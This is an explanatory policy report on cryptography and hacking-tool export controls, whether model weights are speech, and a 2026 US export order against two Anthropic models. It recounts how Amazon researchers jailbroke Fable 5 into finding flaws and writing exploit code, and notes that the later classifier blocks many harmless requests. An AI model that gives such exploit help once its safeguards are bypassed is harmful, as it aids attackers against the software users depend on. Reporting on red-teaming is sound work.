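From the 1970s, American officials tried to limit what cryptographers, who design and break codes, could publish and what encryption software anyone could export. In 2013, a group of countries also agreed to control the export of some hacking tools.

### The NSA's review of cryptography papers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Until then the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had faced little competition from academics. The next year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium with more papers on the subject. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned in a letter that presenting them could lead to prosecution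 under arms export law.

Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers to secure their universities' legal support, and the government took no action.

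Inventors had more trouble. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device and received a secrecy order. If he described his invention to anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Officials lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

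The NSA had serious reasons for concern. The government was still using some coding machines from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last until 2030, so a published discovery could weaken equipment that would be in use for decades. Foreign governments might also learn from published research that their codes were weak, or adopt ones the NSA couldn't break. But Wallerstein pointed out that American businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

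In 1980 a nine-member group that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would remain free to publish regardless of the committee's decision.

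Davida, the group's only dissenter, thought that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review and that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful against real systems.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. In 1989 it said it approved about 93% of submissions, according to a news report that year, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. These figures leave out researchers who never submitted their papers or avoided sensitive topics. However, the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no apparent lasting harm to academic research.

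The government had more influence over researchers who needed its money. In 1980 the NSA objected to grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had each submitted to the National Science Foundation, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. The foundation kept funding cryptography but required Adleman to submit any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. MIT objected to the condition and negotiated different wording.

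A 1989 dispute showed how a customer's influence could make voluntary review less voluntary. Xerox decided not to let its researcher Ralph Merkle publish a paper on encryption, but the programmer John Gilmore posted it online. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox if it published the paper. A Xerox vice president denied that the NSA had influenced the decision. Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's action, but by then the paper was on computers across the network.

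The review system never formally ended, and the National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. It probably became less important as more people entered the field and could publish online without waiting for a journal. The NSA had worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. A few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA used cryptography every day. AI researchers publish far more. If a reviewer raised concerns about 2 in every 46 papers, 10,000 AI papers a year would produce about 435 difficult cases, more than one a day.

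### Encryption as a munition

Well into the 1990s, most strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The controls usually applied to keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. A thousand computers, each testing a million keys a second, would try them all in about 18 minutes.

Each extra bit doubles the time needed to break a key, so a 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own standard for unclassified data, takes 2¹⁶ times as long to break as a 40-bit key. The same thousand computers would need more than two years. A software company without a licence for strong encryption therefore had to sell foreign customers a product that was much easier to break.

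Officials also offered companies a compromise called key escrow, in which someone would hold a spare key that the police could use with legal authority. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that worked this way. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994. In 1995 officials discussed making it easier to export escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits.

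Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department had refused him permission to share the program's source code or his paper describing it. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. A computer turns it into object code, the ones and zeros it runs.

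The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech still applied even though the code could also run on a computer. The two judges also objected that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

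The decision has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled. But *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that other courts adopted much of its reasoning. In 2000 a second appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that encryption source code was protected speech. A third court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs involved speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

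The slogan "code is speech" is therefore too broad. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected to the reasoning in *Junger* by pointing out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone. If that made the padlock speech, almost any object would be speech too.

Trade probably mattered at least as much as Bernstein in loosening the encryption controls. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, cite the end of the Cold War, the demand for computer technology and globalisation. In 2000 the European Union abolished controls on encryption exports between its members. The Clinton administration then loosened its rules for exports to the EU and several other Western countries, although some US controls remain.

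### Spyware and the tools of defence

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to control exports of conventional weapons and dual-use technology. Its members agree on lists of items to control, but each decides how to enforce them and cannot veto another member's sales. China and Israel were still not members in 2019.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for "intrusion software" to its export control list, after reports that repressive governments were using commercial spyware against their opponents. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) supported the aim of protecting activists and dissidents but argued that the wording was far too broad.

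It defined intrusion software as software that was specially designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that also took or altered data or made a program run instructions supplied from outside. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Researchers could therefore still exchange samples of malicious software, at least in theory.

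Besides exchanging samples, defenders need to explain how an attack works and share tools that find similar flaws. Bratus and colleagues called the definitions "overbroad, applying almost universally to elementary building blocks of security research". For example, Microsoft's Detours library changes how a running program behaves, which an attacker might want to do, but programmers use it to repair and monitor software. Bratus and colleagues compared the likely effect to that of the encryption controls, under which the FBI had spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, author of the encryption program PGP, for exporting munitions without a licence.

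In 2015 BIS proposed rules to carry out the agreement. They included a presumption of denial for items with "rootkit" capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence, or capabilities for exploiting zero-days. BIS said penetration-testing tools were the only defensive products it knew the rules would cover, and asked for comments. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, gave several examples of other defensive products they would cover.

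| Tool | How defenders use it | Why the draft would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sandbox | To run captured malicious software in isolation and study it | It communicates with intrusion software |
| Delivery software for ransomware rescue programs | To get a program onto a victim's computer that recovers locked files | The rescue program is itself intrusion software, because it defeats the criminals' protections |
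| Automatic exploit generator | To prove that a flaw is dangerous and needs fixing | It produces intrusion software |
| Deliberately flawed practice program | To train students and run competitions | The exercise involves creating and delivering intrusion software |

Bratus's own work would also have become harder. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so discussing controlled technology with them could have counted as a deemed export. The exemption for published research would not have solved this, because companies often let his group study their products only under non-disclosure agreements. He warned that the rules "may aim to protect researcher communications, but in fact will stifle them".

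These were predictions from someone the rules would have affected, and they don't measure harm. But BIS had asked for examples of defensive tools its draft would cover, and Bratus had found some in ordinary use. The draft never came into force.

Bratus and colleagues had suggested controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that secretly sends out data without the user's or administrator's permission. Spyware has to do this to be useful, but a malware sandbox does not. Their definition was based on the harm the members wanted to prevent, whereas the 2013 wording was based on techniques that both attackers and defenders use.

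In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement clarified their rules so that sharing information across borders to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack would not need a licence. This limited correction took four years. *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) credits Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, with helping to improve the agreement. Moussouris also objected to the US order on Anthropic's models in 2026. China's 2026 draft, which would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, could cause similar problems because defenders also need to find flaws.

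### Are model weights speech?

If the US government required a licence to publish model weights, a developer could argue that this was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. US courts are especially suspicious of such rules, though they sometimes allow them. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though the article drew on public sources. The order ended after a newspaper published similar information.

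Rozenshtein argues that *Bernstein* does not protect weights. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, but weights are billions of numbers used mainly to instruct a machine, and even an expert can't understand them without running the model or analysing it with software. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Securing the Weights* and treat sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

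The opposing argument is based on what language models produce. Paradis, writing in Lawfare in July 2024, argued that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expression. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that readers have a right to receive a model's answers even if no human wrote them. A rule that blocked access to a hosted model could interfere with that right. The argument is weaker against a ban on publishing weights, since most people use AI without downloading a model, but such a ban could affect readers who have no other way to use a particular open model.

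Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, and restrictions on releasing a model an administrative prior restraint. On this view, the government could more easily limit who gets a finished model than stop its developers from explaining how they built it.

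Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also argues that governments can restrict weights because of what they do. It was written by people who disagreed about whether a proposed California safety law was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objection was weak. The *Corley* decision supports their argument, since even a program that counts as speech may be subject to limits on its use. However, a licence based on whether a model can break into computers would be much easier to defend than one based on the political views in its answers.

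The question remains open. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

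The Supreme Court set a precedent for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, when it required censors to decide quickly and to defend a refusal in court. For model weights, similar protections could include a fixed deadline, written reasons and prompt review by a judge. Officials would have to show some of their evidence of danger, perhaps to the judge in private. That would be a modest burden if the danger were real, and it would make it harder for officials to use a licence to punish a company for other reasons.

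The reason BIS gave for exempting open weights from its 2025 Diffusion Rule was economic and social, not constitutional. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the agency said the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left it room to change its mind.

### How far the comparison holds

Encryption mostly protects the people who use it. It can hide a criminal's messages but doesn't help the criminal break into someone else's computer, whereas a frontier model might. Hacking tools are a closer comparison for a model's cyber abilities because security testers and thieves can both use them.

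Frontier models are also much harder to reproduce than encryption software. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and a competent programmer could have rebuilt it from his paper, so controlling the code alone would have achieved little. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so keeping its weights private can deny the capability to most people for a while. The delay may be short, since AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind. If someone publishes the weights, copying them is nearly as easy as copying encryption software.

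In August 2026 an open letter published by Microsoft (2026) compared open-weight models to open-source software, which had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Outsiders can indeed find problems a developer missed, but they can't read weights for mistakes as they can read source code. A developer that fixes a flaw also can't make everyone replace their old copy. Openness therefore helps people find a model's flaws more than it helps them remove them.

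The comparison with cryptography is strongest for papers and training code, which researchers use to explain and check ideas. Controlling them could slow defenders and foreign colleagues while a capable rival worked out the same method. Trained weights give a working capability to far more people than papers or code do, so the failure of encryption controls is a weak argument for publishing the weights of a model that could do serious harm.

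## What did the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models show?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The encryption controls of the 1990s applied to software that crossed a border, whereas these models stayed on servers and people used them over the internet. The order lasted 18 days and, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

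### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

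Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan also cite reports of a dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

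Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called senior officials by the next morning.

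The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers worldwide.

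The letter left US citizens and permanent residents free to use the models, so it did not require a complete shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that customers can sign up without giving their nationality and can hide their location with ordinary software. Even a perfect check would not have stopped an American customer from forwarding the models' answers to someone abroad.

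Customers regained access in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | Open to vetted partners |
| June 12 | Closed to all customers | Closed to all customers |
| June 26 | Still closed | Open to organisations the government approved, including their foreign staff |
| July 1 | Open to the public again | Open to approved US organisations, while talks continued about other partners |

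Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick granted the June 26 exemptions in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He lifted the order on both models on June 30.

### Why lawyers doubted the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had fairly often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign person anywhere.

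The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate rule lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

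Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, but the bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown's lawyers took the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS needed new authority. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing law means, and the three advisory opinions are stronger evidence.

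The rule on deemed exports has a similar problem. It applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that access amounts to a release because a user can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that the regulations don't treat giving someone a program's object code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument still has some force, because Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

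Even if access to a model counts as an export, the military-intelligence rule fits the order poorly. The rule exists to keep technology from the intelligence services of a short list of countries, but the order also applied to civilians elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada. Commerce's letter did not explain how the models would serve military intelligence.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing than most to see a legal basis for the order. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as those that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That theory supports blocking those answers, but it would justify stopping all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them. The company and the government disagreed about whether they could. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told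 Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence supported the order and whether he had followed the consultation process in the 2018 law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether his department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications, by contrast, go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

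No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access abroad, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce can therefore cite the same grounds again, and another short order may also end before a judge can rule on it.

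### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the administration's case publicly. He said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also worried that China might get access to the model or copy it through distillation.

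Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. When it repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same software flaws. All eight models it tried on the single demonstration of an exploit reproduced it, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who had worked on the Wassenaar rules, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the report.

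More than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. The letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories' views on what rival models can do deserve weight, since many of them do this work for a living. Their views on Amazon's findings deserve less, because Moussouris was apparently the only signatory who had read the report.

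Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular bypass. If a criminal could get the same help from several other models, stopping Fable 5 from giving it would have protected almost nobody. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, and this bypass would rank at the bottom of it, although the company had reason to design a scale that gave this result.

The government had a stronger reason to worry about future jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's most dangerous abilities were close. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A minor gap in the safeguards might be an early sign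 of a bigger one, and tests on weaker models cannot rule that out. But blocking one jailbreak technique does not remove this danger. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, so officials who would accept no such risk should have kept the order in place.

Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself, naming CAISI as the body that does this work. The government has not published that assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

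The hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July showed that Mythos 5 could do real damage. But they do little to justify the order, because a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented them. They happened during Anthropic's own tests, with some safeguards off and the internet left connected by mistake.

### What the order cost defenders

Moussouris mainly objected that the order took a tool from defenders while attackers still had plenty of others. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, which requires much the same abilities as an attack. She expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 within months. She also compared the order with the 2013 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. The vetted organisations abroad that had been using Mythos to secure their own systems lost access to it overnight.

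The loss of access lasted under three weeks, and nobody has measured how much harm it did. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and if they were as good at routine security work as the order's critics argued, most defenders could have managed with them. The harm would have been greatest for the partners using Mythos 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss.

The damage to trust may last longer. R Street argued that the order showed other countries that the United States could cut off American AI at any time without giving a reason, and that this would encourage them to develop their own or buy elsewhere. A British or Japanese hospital that depends on a US model now has to plan for that possibility, however good its own security is.

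### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic got its models back after adding the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5's classifiers already deliberately blocked many requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past them should therefore reach only low-risk material, and Anthropic says this is all Amazon's technique reached. The company had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch and made the margin larger than for any earlier model.

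When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings in Anthropic's tests, so the change probably does little to hinder an attacker who already has access to Opus 4.8. It also inconveniences honest programmers by blocking more of their harmless requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the organisations most in need of AI's help would suffer most, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos. She also expected other US developers to make their models overcautious to avoid similar orders.

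Anthropic's promises to the government may prove more useful than the classifier. The company agreed to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help government testers, provide computing power for their work, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the June dispute, because the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The two sides had never agreed on what kind of finding would justify withdrawing a model or how long the company would have to respond.

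### Who will report the next jailbreak?

Amazon first told Anthropic about the flaw, as is the norm in computer security. Within days, the government had also based an order on the finding that shut down the product. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

Some researchers who find a bypass will now decide to say nothing, because a report might take a model away from millions of users, including their own employers, and antagonize an important supplier. Developers may become reluctant to let outsiders test their models if a modest finding can reach the White House before anyone has judged how serious it is. A rival could also exaggerate a finding to get a competitor's model withdrawn. Amazon's warning was more credible because it had a large stake in Anthropic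 and stood to lose money if the model failed, but officials can't count on the next report coming from an investor.

The order may also have helped by giving every developer a strong reason to take jailbreak reports seriously. Anthropic set up a team to monitor reports of important jailbreaks around the clock, and opened its bounty programme for Fable 5. There are no public figures on whether researchers have since reported more or fewer jailbreaks.

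Anthropic says it got 90 minutes, while software makers usually get weeks to repair a flaw. That was enough time to switch a model off but not to reproduce the finding, compare it with what other models can do, and train a new classifier. Officials could instead agree on response times with developers in advance, demanding an immediate pause for a jailbreak that threatens a power grid and allowing two weeks for one that adds nothing to what existing tools can do. They could also promise that nobody who reports a flaw in good faith will be named publicly.

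The order also made the repair harder because the government treated access as a deemed export, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, even in the company's own offices. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The exemption of June 26 let foreign employees use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but it kept the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that needed the repair. A control on a specific training method would affect employees from only a few countries, whereas this order also shut out those from close allies.

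### A voluntary framework that few people have read

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had taken a gentler approach. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The executive order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new AI models. R Street reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, but the president dropped it after industry leaders objected that it would slow American companies down.

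OpenAI was the first to be affected. On June 26 it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

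Officials finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on White House meetings about it who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log everyone who uses it. These requirements resemble the controls RAND recommends for model weights, so the review could improve security even if the testers find nothing.

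The framework leaves out open-weight models, so the government has arranged to review only closed releases, which are easier to reverse. This may matter little while the best American models are closed, but it would matter much more if a leading US company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

Smaller developers knew little about the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies still had questions in September about whom to contact in government, who would see their models, and which models the framework covered.

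### Is this a licensing system?

Groups with very different politics have concluded that the US now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, pointed to the combined effect of the order against Anthropic, the delay to GPT-5.6 and the secret framework. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June 2 order had in practice made approval compulsory for frontier models. R Street called the action against Fable 5 exactly the kind of mandatory clearance that the June 2 order had ruled out.

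The administration can answer that no law requires companies to join the framework and that it has used export controls against only one developer. It also approved GPT-5.6 in less time than many export licences take. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more security.

But at the same hearing, according to S&P Global, he warned that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the route in the executive order, and said companies now knew this. An official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A company that believes both statements will ask for permission, whatever the framework is called. For the few frontier developers, this works like a licensing requirement, although it is uncertain whether the government has the legal power to refuse permission.

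In some respects the framework is worse than a formal licence. An applicant for an ordinary export licence can read the control list, knows roughly how long a decision should take, and can expect several departments to review the application. The framework has no published criteria a developer could use to show it had met the standard, and the June order gave Anthropic no specific reasons to challenge. Officials could favour one company over another without outsiders being able to tell. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, described the approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and noted that the same agency had a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China.

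There is good reason to classify the questions in the hacking tests, because publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. Those reasons don't justify classifying the deadlines, the grounds for refusing a release or the way to appeal.

Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for this power over models that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks, along with protections against political favouritism. The company complained that the June order followed no transparent legal process. Rozenshtein thinks only Congress can create one, with meaningful standards and a defined procedure.

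Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to release the key ones. A developer outside the small group that attended the August meetings still has to ask officials whether the rules apply to its next model.

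## Have export controls kept advanced AI from rivals?

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The chip controls have clearly limited China's computing power. They have probably slowed its development of AI models too, though by much less than the shortage of chips would suggest. It is much less certain that this delay has made anyone safer, because that depends on what other countries and companies do with the extra time.

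### China's computing power

Satellite images give the best view of China's largest data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside, probably about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. A 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the site has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

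The true figure for Horinger could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Horinger is still big enough to train a large model. Running at 40% of their top speed, 81,000 H100s would take about five weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned US rule on model weights. Colossus 2 would take less than three days. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from training one good model, but it limits how many experiments the company can run first and how many customers it can serve afterwards. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted this combination of similar benchmark scores and very unequal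 computing power.

China can't quickly make up the difference with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about a 25th as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only a ninth of the computing power.

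Huawei's chips are nevertheless serving users. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Weaker chips can serve users more easily than they can train models, because the developer can divide the requests among many small groups of chips. Some companies say they have also trained large models on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 such chips.

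### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use many American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

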